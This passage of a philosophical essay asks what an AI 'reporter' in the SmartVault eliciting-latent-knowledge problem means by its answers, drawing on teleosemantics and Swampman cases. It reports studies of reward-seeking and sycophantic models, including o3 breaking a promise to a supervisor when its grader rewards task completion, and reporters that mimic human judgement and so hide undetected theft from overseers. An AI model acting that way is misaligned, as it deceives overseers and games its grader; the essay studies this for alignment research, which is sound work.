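| 100 wrong through random slips | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 100 wrong because of the software fault | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.010 |

A gap of 460 nats (about 660 bits) does not necessarily determine which reporter training produces. If training trades off fit against simplicity, a translator that took 660 fewer bits to specify than the simulator would cancel the gap, and 660 bits is about the information in a line of typed text. Christiano and colleagues expect any training method that favours honest reporters to have a "margin of error" of this sort. They think that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the method could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. The mistakes about glare are a hundred times as frequent as that limit.

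They are fairly hopeful about reducing such mistakes. Trainers could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, train another AI to point out how a labeller might have been fooled, and recheck the few examples that have an unusual influence on the reporter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose discussion of the problem they cite, expects more trouble with sufficiently powerful AI. He argues that the best possible predictor of the labels "will always pass through" the person who supplies them.

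Training favoured agreement with people over truth on all 100 questions where people made mistakes about glare, but this may not settle what all the answers mean. One could argue that the mistakes create the fact about selection, because training can't select between two dispositions that never differ in their results. But by that argument a single mistake would be enough, even though it would produce a gap of only 4.6 nats. Correcting one label in 10,000 could then change the meaning of every answer, even if the weights came out almost the same.

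Sober's toy suggests a better view. The toy selects for size even when all the green balls are small. If we add a few large green balls, they get stuck near the top, which shows that colour wasn't what got the others through. Similarly, the mistakes about glare show what the loss responds to, and it responds to the same thing when the labels are correct.

But these cases show only that the loss depends on the labels. When a software fault records a label that differs from the person's judgement, training rewards the answer that matches the label, just as it rewards the answer that matches the judgement when the person is wrong about the diamond. If content depended on which answer training rewards in such conflicts, the reporter's answers would be about labels rather than what people judge.

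Whether copying the labellers' mistakes counts as error also depends on what one already takes the answers to mean. Suppose a jeweller taught an apprentice to recognise diamonds but was always wrong about stones seen under yellow light, and the apprentice learned to make the same mistake. We would say that the jeweller passed on a false belief about diamonds, rather than that the apprentice learned a truth about the jeweller. On the world reading, the simulator likewise learned 100 errors from its labellers, while on the human-judgement reading it got 100 more questions right. The 460 nats measure how strongly training favoured copying people, which is compatible with both readings.

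### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Some philosophers think the frog's signal has no single exact content. Papineau held in 1998 that content is indeterminate in creatures without beliefs and desires. By 2016 he had abandoned this view and tied content to a system's specific job, an idea he took from Neander. Daniel Dennett thought the indeterminacy was not a problem. Karl Bergman defended it in 2021, arguing that it resembles ordinary vagueness and that there are good reasons to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs. He also thinks it explains why philosophers still disagree about the frog.

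A similar view of the reporter is quite plausible, at least if the labels were perfect and we consider the training alone. The diamond, the judgement and the label coincided in every episode, and each helped to cause the result. The principles for choosing between them conflict: directness favours the label, Neander's requirement of sensitivity excludes the judgement, and looking for what explains the pattern favours the diamond. Each principle has some support from examples about animals, but in those examples no person came between the world and the reward. Which principle we extend to the reporter may simply be a matter of convention.

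Even with this indeterminacy, "yes" would be true when every candidate meaning made it true and false when every candidate made it false, which covers all the easy cases. We also couldn't switch between meanings as it suited us. Shea discusses a brain system that judges the colour of a display of dots. It may be indeterminate whether one of its states represents that most of the dots are red or that the overall density of colour is mostly red. But if that state concerns the majority of the dots, the state that registers what will earn a reward must too, because otherwise the two together wouldn't explain the system's choices. Similarly, if the reporter's "yes" is about what people would judge, its answer that the diamond is in a robber's pack must also be about what people would judge.

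Systematic mistakes make the view less attractive, because the diamond no longer coincides with the other candidates throughout training. The greater problem is that the indeterminacy extends to undetectable theft, which is the reason for wanting a reporter. We can leave undecided whether a frog is wrong about a black pellet, because hardly anything depends on the answer. But if the reporter said "yes" after an undetectable theft, its answer would be false on the world reading and true on the human-judgement reading, and nothing would make it either an error or correct. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong, and this answer, taken as a signal, could not be. The English sentence would still be false, but that is because of how English speakers have used those words, not because of anything in the training.

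Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a similar difficulty with image recognition. They imagine a device trained on photographs that people have sorted by whether they show a stop sign. We know from the training only that the device responds to *some* property that most of the photographs with stop signs have and most of the others lack. A few pieces of coloured tape on a stop sign may keep the device from responding to it. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is a misclassification only if the device was a stop sign detector in the first place. Otherwise, we have only learned which property it was responding to.

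The overseer could treat the reporter's answers as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash, instead of asking whether they are true. She would estimate the probability that the diamond is there given a "yes", and she could sensibly rely less on the reporter when a plan was too complicated for anyone to check. Cappelen and Dever consider this approach for their detector and doubt that it avoids the problem. To rely on the detector with new photographs, we need a reason to expect that the property it responds to will still go with stop signs, and the two piles don't provide one. They suspect that a satisfactory account of when such evidence is reliable would come very close to a theory of content. The overseer has the same difficulty, because she can't estimate from the easy cases how often "yes" goes with a diamond when the tampering is too good for people to detect.

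## Do two reporters with the same training mean the same thing?

Suppose two laboratories train reporters on copies of the same predictor, with the same easy cases and labels, so that the reporters differ only in their random starting weights. One laboratory gets a direct translator and the other a human simulator, but neither can tell which it has, because both reporters match every label. If content depends only on which answers the training rewarded, "yes" means the same thing from both reporters, however each one produces it.

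### Verdicts on a hidden theft

A thief now takes the diamond and corrupts the camera so that it still shows one. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions to the problem, compares a case like this with one in which the footage is the same but the diamond is safe. Only the direct translator gives different answers in the two cases, "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" after the theft. The table shows whether each reporter's answer after the theft is true, assuming the predictor has modelled the theft correctly.

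| What the answers are about | Translator's "no" | Simulator's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | True | False |
| What a human would judge | False | True |
| What the predictor's state represents | True | False |
| Whatever each reporter's own mechanism tracks | True | True |

In the bottom row, the translator's answer is about the diamond and the simulator's is about how the footage would look to a person, so the answers don't conflict and neither is wrong.

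On the world reading, the simulator has failed, which is the verdict Christiano and colleagues want. On the human-judgement reading, the translator misrepresents, because it reports the truth about the diamond instead of what a human would judge.

### Misrepresenting by telling the truth

On the human-judgement reading, the translator's "no" is wrong. That result is less absurd than it sounds, though it looks like a reason to reject the reading. Suppose a newspaper hires someone to forecast a jury's verdict. The forecaster works out that the defendant did it and predicts a conviction, but a forged alibi fools the jury, which acquits. The forecast was wrong even though the forecaster was right about the crime. If the reporter's job is to forecast what people would judge, the translator's "no" is wrong in the same way. It sounds right to us partly because we read it as the English word "no",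 which is a true answer whichever reporter prints it.

The overseer would much prefer the translator, but that doesn't matter either, because people can want something that fails at its function. Miners used to take canaries underground because the birds collapsed from carbon monoxide before people did. Collapsing was a failure of the canary's own functions, and it was what the miners kept the bird for. An overseer could likewise want a reporter that fails at its function whenever people would be fooled. So the table doesn't refute the human-judgement reading, but it does show that, on this reading, what an answer means differs from what we want from it.

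The human-judgement reading has a drawback, though. Shea wants a theory of content on which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. An overseer who sends guards whenever the translator says "no" will recover the diamond after each hidden theft. On the human-judgement reading, each of these successes depends on a false answer. False answers sometimes lead to success by luck, but luck would not explain success every time. A defender can reply that these successes are the overseer's, and that the reporter succeeds by matching labels. That reply is consistent, but it means that the content of the answers doesn't help explain why they are worth having.

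The human-judgement reading also implies that the translator's answers are about something no part of the translator computes. This counts against the reading only if a reporter's mechanism helps determine what its answers mean.

### Shea on how a system does its task

In Shea's theory, content depends on the steps a system actually goes through as well as the outcome it produces. He calls the information that fixes content *unmediated explanatory information*. It must explain, without mediation, how the system performs its task, and it must do so through an algorithm that the system's components carry out.

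Shea compares this with a method in neuroscience. People choose repeatedly between pairs of abstract images, and the chance that each image brings a reward keeps changing. Researchers list several algorithms that could produce these choices. Each algorithm uses certain quantities, such as the reward a person expects or how surprising the last outcome was, and the researchers look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with those quantities. If they find only one algorithm's quantities, the brain is probably using that algorithm. The two reporters pose the same kind of problem, since their answers in the easy cases fit both algorithms and only their internal workings differ.

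Suppose both reporters have the task of matching labels. The translator starts with states that register what occupies each point in space, uses them to form a state that registers where the diamond is, and then prints an answer. The middle state's correlation with the diamond helps only indirectly with matching labels, so strictly speaking, that state should be about people's judgements rather than the diamond.

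But Shea warns against applying the requirement so strictly that it merges the stages of a process. The middle layer of ALCOVE, his example of a sorting network, carries information about an object's category as well as about which object it is, and strengthening either correlation would improve the sorting equally. He still says the layer represents individual objects, because saying that both stages represent categories would leave out a step. By the same reasoning, saying that all the translator's states are about human judgements would leave out the first step in how it gets its answers, which is finding the diamond.

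So the translator's inner states can be about the diamond even though its output's function is to match a label. In the same way, a student who works out the year of a battle to please an examiner is still thinking about the battle.

The content of the output is harder to settle. ALCOVE's final stage groups many objects into two categories. The translator also groups many positions under the answer "in the vault", but it has no later stage that turns a fact about the diamond into a prediction of somebody's opinion. This is a reason to give the output the same content as the state that triggers it. But Shea gives ALCOVE's output two contents, that the object belongs to category A and that it will go into box A. The translator's output might similarly mean both that the diamond is gone and that "no" is the answer a labeller would give. After the hidden theft, it would be right about the diamond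 and wrong about the labeller.

If the reporters' task is instead to be right about the diamond, the translator's inner states and output are all about the diamond. The human simulator's inner states are still about the footage and what a person would infer from it, because it uses both to reach its answer, but its output is about the diamond and is false after the theft. On Shea's theory, the mechanism largely determines what the inner states are about, while the content of the output depends more on the task. If the two reporters have the same task, their answers could mean the same thing even though their inner states don't.

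A difference in robustness can take a task away from one of the reporters, but it can't give either of them a new one. When a theft is hidden, the translator is still right about the diamond, while the simulator agrees with people, who are wrong. If robustness has to extend to such thefts, only the translator is robustly right, and only the simulator robustly agrees with people. But robustness alone doesn't make either outcome a task function, and the two laboratories used the same feedback and had the same intentions.

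### What training selected each reporter to respond to

Neander requires that selection work on a sensitivity the system actually has, so the mechanism becomes relevant earlier, in the account of what training selected. In one laboratory, training kept weights that made the answer respond to the predictor's information about the diamond, while in the other it kept weights that made the answer respond to the forecast footage. The labels were the same, but the two reporters have different histories if a history includes what their earlier versions were responding to when they scored well.

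Two populations of frogs in identical ponds might eat equally well even though one finds flies by their movement and the other by their smell. If a signal's meaning depends only on what kept the frogs alive, both populations' signals mean "fly". On Neander's view, the first population's signal means that something small and dark is moving, and the second's means that something with a certain smell is near. So if a frog from the first population snapped at a black pellet moving on a string, its signal would still be true.

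Fred Dretske's account of learning supports the same conclusion. As Shea reports it, an animal may already have an internal state that correlates with whether a peanut is on its left or its right. Learning then connects this state to the animal's reaching *because* of that correlation. The account fits the reporter because the predictor has finished learning before anyone trains the reporter. Training connects the reporter's answer to states the predictor already has, and these states were different in the two laboratories. But Dretske's account doesn't explain why training made the connection. Both sets of states predicted the labels perfectly, so one could still say that the correlation with the labels was what mattered in both laboratories.

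If Neander is right, the bottom row of the table applies, and it is hard to say that the simulator got something wrong. Its "yes" would be false only if it wrongly predicted how the footage would look to people, because of a glitch, for example. An overseer who heard "yes" from one reporter and "no" from the other would be wrong to conclude that one of them was mistaken. She also couldn't find out what either answer meant without examining the reporter that gave it.

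Examining the reporter may not be enough, because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, a human simulator could be so scrambled that nobody could recognise it from its parts. The Center also expects that a system trained to compress the predictor's state would in practice translate in some places and imitate people in others. The meaning of such a reporter's answers would vary from question to question. Its "yes" might be about the diamond when someone asked about the pedestal, and about human opinion when someone asked about the camera.

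Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, proposes removing success from the theory of content. He objects to Shea's assumption that representations exist to explain successful behaviour. In his view, cognitive science tries to explain why behaviour departs from chance, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. For instance, people who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to say "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Psychologists explain this with representations, yet saying "lamp" is neither a success nor a failure.

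Under this approach, we would look for the best model of each reporter's answers, including those it gives when a theft is hidden. The best model of the translator would have a variable for the diamond, and the best model of the simulator would have one for the look of the footage. We would not need to decide which of the labels' causes training had selected for. But that decision was also supposed to determine when a reporter's answer is wrong. Without it, a change in the simulator's accuracy during a hidden theft looks like just another fact about its behavior, and the theory needs some other standard of error.

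### Which mechanism training produces

If the mechanism matters even a little, it is worth knowing which one training tends to produce. An experiment to find out needs cases in which the judge is wrong and the experimenter knows the truth. The Alignment Research Center describes a suitable series of thefts. In each, the thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched room, and each time the screen goes up faster. On the tenth theft it goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. A direct translator would give much the same answer about the ninth and tenth thefts, whereas a human simulator would switch abruptly from "no" to "yes".

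Researchers usually create such conflicts by replacing the fallible human with a weaker AI model or a deliberately faulty reward. Two projects from 2023 established this approach. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used models that had learned to make systematic errors when a certain name appeared in the prompt, and looked for the right answers in their internal activations. The other, by Burns and colleagues, trained strong models on the answers of weak ones. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model in that project, supervised only by a GPT-2-level model, closed a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. Although it was trained to reproduce the weak model's labels, it didn't simply learn to simulate the weak model.

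Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain how this can happen for linear learners, which are much simpler than the models in that experiment. Write f for the true answers and f + e for the supervisor's labels, where e is the supervisor's error. In the main case they study, the student can represent only certain patterns. Let P pick out the part of a function that the student can represent and Q the part that it can't. The mean squared errors are then

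supervisor: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student: ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².

The student copies the errors it can represent but not the ones it can't, and it also misses any part of the truth it can't represent. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two imaginary worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. So what a student learns depends on the student as well as on the labels. A reporter powerful enough to represent every human mistake would inherit them all. But in the easy cases e is zero, so the formula gives no reason to expect either a translator or a simulator.

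Two runs can also diverge with the same model and the same rewards, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was, so agreeing sometimes earned a higher reward. Models with ordinary training agreed with wrong answers 47.9% of the time, about as often as the untrained model (47.4%). The researchers also trained models with prompts that described how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a description of an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, these models agreed with wrong answers only 21.6% of the time on average.

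That average covers nine runs that differed only in their random seeds. Six learned to respond strongly to the description of the evaluator, and the other three remained as ready to agree as the original model. This is close to the case of the two laboratories. However, the six successful runs may not be direct translators. A strict evaluator rewards the truth, so a model that tells the truth when its prompt describes one may still be working out what the evaluator would reward.

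Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test of whether a model aims at what its developers intend or at what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. So the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while company leaders insist on honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences. If the two copies then behave differently, each doing what the grader in its documents rewards, the model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader.

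They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Training that rewarded models for cheating on coding tests had a similar effect. After such training, gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

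The trend in o3 comes from one training run, and the method can err. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models trained to please the grader, users and company leaders respectively. It identified the right target in most tests, but on three of the four sets of coding tasks it placed the model trained to please users slightly closer to the grader. Still, the trend suggests that a mechanism can change while the same kind of feedback continues, which matters for theories that rely on history. A reporter might begin as a translator and end as a simulator, and Neander's theory would then need a rule about which part of its history counts.

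A reward-seeking model differs somewhat from a human simulator, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader. A simulator could draw a person's conclusions from the footage without representing anybody as the person who draws them. But a similar test might work on the reporter. One could teach one copy that the labellers had only the video and another that they had also inspected the vault, then compare the copies' answers, which shouldn't differ if the reporter is a direct translator.

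Two toy models suggest why training might favour one mechanism. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a very simple system earned rewards for the quality of its actions, and a trait correlated with quality also became more common, although the reward didn't depend on it. The trait couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it. Being right about the diamond might spread in the same way if training rewards only agreement with people, provided the reporter has some tendency towards it at the start. The forum post *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at first.

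Training might also produce a reporter that is neither a translator nor a simulator. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the hope behind the SmartVault's easy cases. One of their methods trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on easy labelled statements and then applied it to harder material. When the task was to judge whether published claims by politicians and others were factually correct, the probe's verdicts matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. The same was true of nearly all the other methods they tried. They suggest that these methods pick up whatever feature stands out most to the model. A reporter could likewise learn to track something that stood out in the easy cases but was neither the diamond nor anybody's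 opinion.

The closest existing thing to a reporter may be a verbaliser, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers report what is in the activations. On a common set of factual questions, a trained verbaliser scored 0.64 on average. The same underlying model also scored 0.64 when given only the text the other model had read, without the activations. The researchers then taught the other model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, that the verbaliser could not have known on its own, and the verbaliser's accuracy on these facts was 0.00.

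In the reverse test, the verbaliser had information about the invented people that the model it was describing lacked. A faithful translator should have scored zero. Instead, the trained verbaliser gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, which means it was reporting its own information as if it came from the other model. Li and colleagues used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. But their results show that a device can take the relevant activations as input and do well on the usual tests while making little use of what those activations contain.

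Looking inside a model for a state that tracks the truth is also difficult. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) cautions that probes for truth probably pick up the overlap between the facts and what people widely believe, since language models learn mostly from human writing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people in some past era believed with ones that people of that era also took to be false. The direction in the model's activations that separated these two groups was almost at right angles to the direction that separated true statements from false ones. So a single model may carry separate information about what is true and about what people would say is true. Even finding a state that tracks the diamond wouldn't show that the reporter's answer depends on it.

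### Why such results can't choose a theory of content

All these experiments test what a model's output depends on. This is the evidence a theory like Neander's needs, and it can rule out particular claims about content. For example, if content depends on what a device responds to, a score of 0.00 means that the verbaliser's answers were not about what the other model knew of the invented people.

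But the evidence can't show that content *should* depend on what a device responds to. Someone who thinks that rewards alone fix content will say that "correct" means the same thing in all nine runs by Harris and colleagues, and that some runs are more accurate than others. A follower of Neander will say that it may mean different things in different runs. They can agree about every measurement, so more runs wouldn't settle the disagreement. Philosophers disagree in the same way about frogs, even though biologists know exactly which cells fire when a frog snaps.

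The experimenters also make assumptions about content when they describe their results. Højmark and colleagues say that their documents change a model's *beliefs* about its grader. The figures of 87% and 9% don't depend on that description, but the claim that the model acts on such a belief assumes that some of its states are about graders. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem when they ask whether the concepts in their documents match the model's own.

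The overseer may not need to settle what the reporters mean before deciding which one to trust. If experiments showed that her reporter's answers followed the predictor's information about the diamond, and didn't change with what a viewer would see, she would have a reason to rely on that reporter during a hidden theft. This would be so whether its "no" was a true statement about the diamond or a false one about people.

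## Would a duplicate without a history mean anything?

We can imagine two reporters with exactly the same weights, only one of which came from training. They would answer every question identically. But if meaning depends on a history of selection, the trained reporter's "yes" might mean something while the other's means nothing.

Donald Davidson introduced the best-known case of this kind in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write his articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought that Swampman still can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes. Millikan had imagined a similar accident in 1984 and reached a similar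 verdict. In *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996), she explains that Davidson was worried about the replica's lack of a personal past, whereas she was worried about its lack of an evolutionary one.

Many philosophers think the story refutes teleosemantics. Swampman would apparently notice that he was standing in water and look for a dry bank to sit on. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, admits that it seems odd to deny this. If Swampman has thoughts but no history of selection, thoughts don't depend on such a history.

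### Four files with the same weights

The same reporter weights file can come about in several ways. Suppose a laboratory has trained a human simulator, and somebody copies its weights to another machine. The copy has never gone through a training step, but it contains these numbers because the original did, and the original contained them because training kept them. Similarly, in Papineau's example, copies of *Moby Dick* are alike because they all derive from one original. Shea allows a lineage, as well as an individual, to have a function. So the copy plausibly inherits the original's functions on all these theories, and on Neander's too. It would be a serious problem if it didn't, because laboratories usually deploy a copy of the file that training produced.

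Now suppose an engineer who understands the predictor works out every weight by calculation and types it in. Nothing selected these weights, but the engineer had a purpose, so the file has a derived function on Millikan's theory and, if it works robustly, a designed task function on Shea's. What its "yes" means depends on what the engineer was trying to make. The main argument for the human-judgement reading doesn't apply, because no label ever rewarded this file for anything. (An engineer who typed in the weights from a printout of the trained file would just be copying it.)

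The coincidental duplicate has neither kind of history. A power surge scrambles an unused disk, and the resulting bits happen to match the trained weights. With a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2^16,000,000. Nobody knows that the file exists. If another accident set it running, Millikan, Papineau, Neander and Shea would all have to say that its answers meant nothing, and so weren't even false. Its "yes" wouldn't be an English word either, for the same reason that an ant's tracks wouldn't be one if they happened to spell "yes".

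Finally, suppose engineers find this duplicate, see that it gives the right answers in easy cases, and install it in the SmartVault. Papineau's *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* discusses a similar case, which David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson devised as an objection to teleosemantics. A surgeon plans to replace a defective part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant. Overnight, stray molecules form a perfect replica of the implant, and the surgeon uses the replica by mistake. If the replica restores the patient's missing beliefs, it would be absurd for the patient to complain about its origins.

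Unlike the surgeon, the engineers know what they are installing and choose it for a job. Shea says functions of this kind require somebody to have "designed or co-opted" the system, and Millikan allows a screwdriver to get a derived function from the person using it. The duplicate would therefore have the function of reporting accurately on the diamond as soon as the engineers installed it. After some months of successful use, the consumer argument would support the same conclusion without relying on the engineers' intentions.

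Some philosophers, including Bence Nanay, define a thing's function by the benefits it would bring rather than the benefits it has brought. On this view, the files can differ in function only if their circumstances differ. The table shows which kinds of function each file could have.

| File | From past selection | From people's purposes | From possible benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the trained weights | Yes, inherited | Yes, the trainers' | Yes |
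| Written by hand | No | Yes, the engineer's | Yes |
| Coincidental duplicate that nobody has found | No | No | Yes |
| Coincidental duplicate in use | Only after its successes have kept it in use | Yes, the users' | Yes |

The world reading fits the duplicate in use better than it fits the trained reporter. Training rewarded the trained reporter for agreeing with people, so its "yes" after a hidden theft might be true. The duplicate was never rewarded for that and gets all its functions from people who wanted to know about the diamond, so its "yes" would be false. The contrast is weaker if the engineers chose the duplicate because it scored well against human labels, since agreement with people would then help to explain why it is in the vault.

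### Kinds that share a history

Teleosemanticists have often replied that Swampman isn't really a thinker, however much he resembles one. Karen Neander's paper on the subject is called "Swampcow". According to Millikan, Neander pointed out that biologists define species by descent, which excludes Swampman from the human species, and said that philosophers shouldn't interfere with that definition. By the same definition, an accidental replica of a cow wouldn't be a cow.

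Millikan agrees about species but thinks somebody still has to show why it matters, because otherwise the dispute might be only about words. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that we can learn about some of them from others. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs' genes are copies of their ancestors' genes and similar pressures have kept frogs similar. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, because they have the same inner constitution. Someone who heard Swampman speak French could tell what Davidson's accent was like. But Swampman has no such connection to humans in general. He has a salivation reflex because he duplicates one particular human who had one.

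This argument is less persuasive for the reporter. The overseer wants to know about one file, not reporters in general, and whatever she learns about how the trained reporter behaves will also be true of its duplicate, because the weights are the same. Shea raises a related doubt about Swampman. He would fall off a cliff like anyone else, so some generalisations about humans apply to him even though he has no human history. We would still need to show that generalisations about content don't.

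Millikan also argues that Swampman's present dispositions don't determine what his thoughts are about, and this argument applies better to the reporter. Swampman is disposed to greet Davidson's wife, but he would also greet an Australian lookalike who moved to Berkeley, and he wouldn't recognise the wife in a good enough disguise. To call these responses mistakes, we have to decide which possible situations count, and Millikan argues that his present dispositions give us no principled way to do so. Counting only normal conditions doesn't help, because what is normal for a person's use of a concept depends on where and how that person learned it, and Swampman hasn't learned anything.

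The duplicate reporter is disposed to say "yes" when the diamond is there and the footage is clear, and also when the diamond has gone and a corrupted camera still shows it. Nothing in its weights marks either answer as a mistake. We can look up the cases in which training rewarded the original reporter's answers, even if it is hard to say what training was rewarding, but the duplicate has no such record. Millikan writes that if Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, "that is as much its function as thinking". She accepts that, without a history, his brain does not have the function of thinking.

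### Imaginary and actual accidents

Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation actually is, so it doesn't have to fit imaginary cases. People recognise water by its look and taste, and chemists discovered that the liquid they recognise is H₂O. Some other clear, drinkable liquid might have filled the lakes, but that possibility is no objection to chemistry. Similarly, according to teleosemantics, the states that actually play the role of beliefs and desires are states with histories of selection. Swampman is no objection because he doesn't exist.

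Papineau once argued that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether that made it all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau thought it clearly didn't. He now says that we care morally about the role beliefs and desires play, whatever plays it. The patient with the accidental implant has the same attitude, and an overseer would presumably have it toward her reporter.

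Papineau accepts that actual cases would threaten teleosemantics, because if there were lots of actual Swamppeople, it would be false that the states playing the role of beliefs have histories of selection. Nobody is going to meet Swampman or a chance duplicate of a reporter with a million weights, but a very small reporter is easy to duplicate by chance. Suppose a toy reporter has ten weights, each with four possible values, so that there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible weight files. A computer that generated that many files at random would have about a 63% chance of producing the trained one at least once.

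Papineau could reply that nothing with ten weights represents anything. He could also treat the duplicates as exceptions, as he thinks chemists may do with a few rare molecules of heavy water, though he says too many exceptions would refute the theory. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that we can't dismiss Swampman as fictitious, because one can make the same objection using real organisms.

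Peter Schulte has questioned the comparison with water. Being H₂O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection doesn't seem to explain what a brain state does now. The state's internal structure explains that, and Swampman has the same structure. Papineau answers that the essence of a kind explains why its typical features occur together in its members. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop, because similar pressures shaped them to catch insects in flight. Representational systems also share features, such as recognising one thing from many different stimuli and adjusting their responses by learning, and Papineau thinks selection explains this too.

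That may be a good reason to include history in a definition of representation. But Papineau concedes that theories without history can be just as good at explaining when an animal's behaviour will succeed, and that history might add little to our understanding of how representation works today. Most of the overseer's questions are about how the reporter's representations work now.

### Swamp systems that acquire a past

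Shea accepts that a swamp system has no content when it first appears, and argues this is the right result for the simple systems his theory covers. Content is supposed to explain success and failure, and he thinks a new swamp system has neither. He leaves open whether a swamp human's conscious thoughts have content from the start.

His example is a toy robot that moves along a line and stops at a point T. One register, r, tracks the robot's position and another, t, holds a fixed target value. The difference δ = t − r controls the wheels until it reaches zero. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles such a robot by chance, and then a random event changes t so that the robot stops at another point, T′. We could say that it now fails to reach T or that it now succeeds in reaching T′, and nothing about the robot makes one description better than the other. But suppose the robot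 had already recharged a few times from a power source at T. Then it is still running, and was still disposed to go to T, partly because it had gone there before. If a fault in computing δ now sends it to T′, that is a failure, and we can explain the failure by saying that δ misrepresents the distance to T.

Shea makes the same point with two swamp systems that could be called Catcher and Misser. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably puts its hand slightly to one side, so objects glance off the edge. If an outcome counted as a success just because a system reliably produced it, Misser would fail whenever it accidentally caught something, and a fault that turned Catcher into Misser would do Catcher no harm. Missing objects is a failure only given a history in which catching them has brought some benefit.

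The history required can be very short. A swamp system that learns from feedback soon acquires functions, and so does a swamp organism whose behaviour helps it survive. Shea finds this much easier to accept than what he describes as the standard teleosemantic view, that a creature with no evolutionary past would have no contents even after a long life of learning. Landau and Keren take his account to suggest that language models need not have an evolutionary past to represent things. This is a reasonable conclusion about models that have learned, but it doesn't extend to the coincidental duplicate, which has no history of learning.

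### A duplicate that never learns

Suppose the duplicate in the SmartVault is also frozen, so its weights don't change however its answers turn out. Then learning can't give it a stabilised function, and neither can survival, which counts only for organisms. That leaves evolutionary success, which Shea intends to include selection on culturally transmitted traits. If laboratories kept copying the duplicate because it protected their diamonds, and stopped using files that didn't, later copies would exist because earlier ones had succeeded. Shea doesn't discuss software, but this looks like selection of the right kind. A single duplicate that one overseer used for thirty years without copying it would not get a function this way.

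A frozen duplicate could get content without selection among copies, because people can give it a function by choosing it for a job. But that function depends on what they are thinking when they choose it. For the duplicate to get content from its own record of success, as a swamp macaque does, Shea's definition seems to require copies.

His toy robot doesn't fit this definition because it isn't an organism. Yet he says that reaching T becomes one of its functions because recharging there has helped it persist. He may intend the robot only as a simple stand-in for an organism. But if we take the example at face value, much the same reasoning applies to the overseer's duplicate. She would have switched it off if it had kept losing diamonds, so it is still running partly because its answers were right.

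Shea restricts the survival condition to organisms to exclude things like a leaking gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The condition could cover the duplicate and still exclude the hose. The hose leaks whatever happens around it, so its leaking isn't robust, whereas the duplicate gives different answers to different inputs. The duplicate does depend on somebody's decision to keep it, while the robot recharges itself. But the child who learns to clap depends on a parent's smile, and Shea counts that as a source of function. Extending the condition to machines that people keep because they work would be a small change to his theory, and it would give the duplicate's "yes" content about the diamond.

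### Whether the missing meaning explains anything

Suppose a disk fault replaces the trained reporter with its coincidental duplicate. The overseer gets the same answers she would have gotten otherwise, so she sends guards on the same nights and keeps or loses the diamond just the same. If the duplicate's answers mean nothing, then we don't need meaning to explain why they are useful, and it is hard to see why we would need it to explain why the trained reporter's identical answers are useful. This is the most serious objection to making meaning depend on history.

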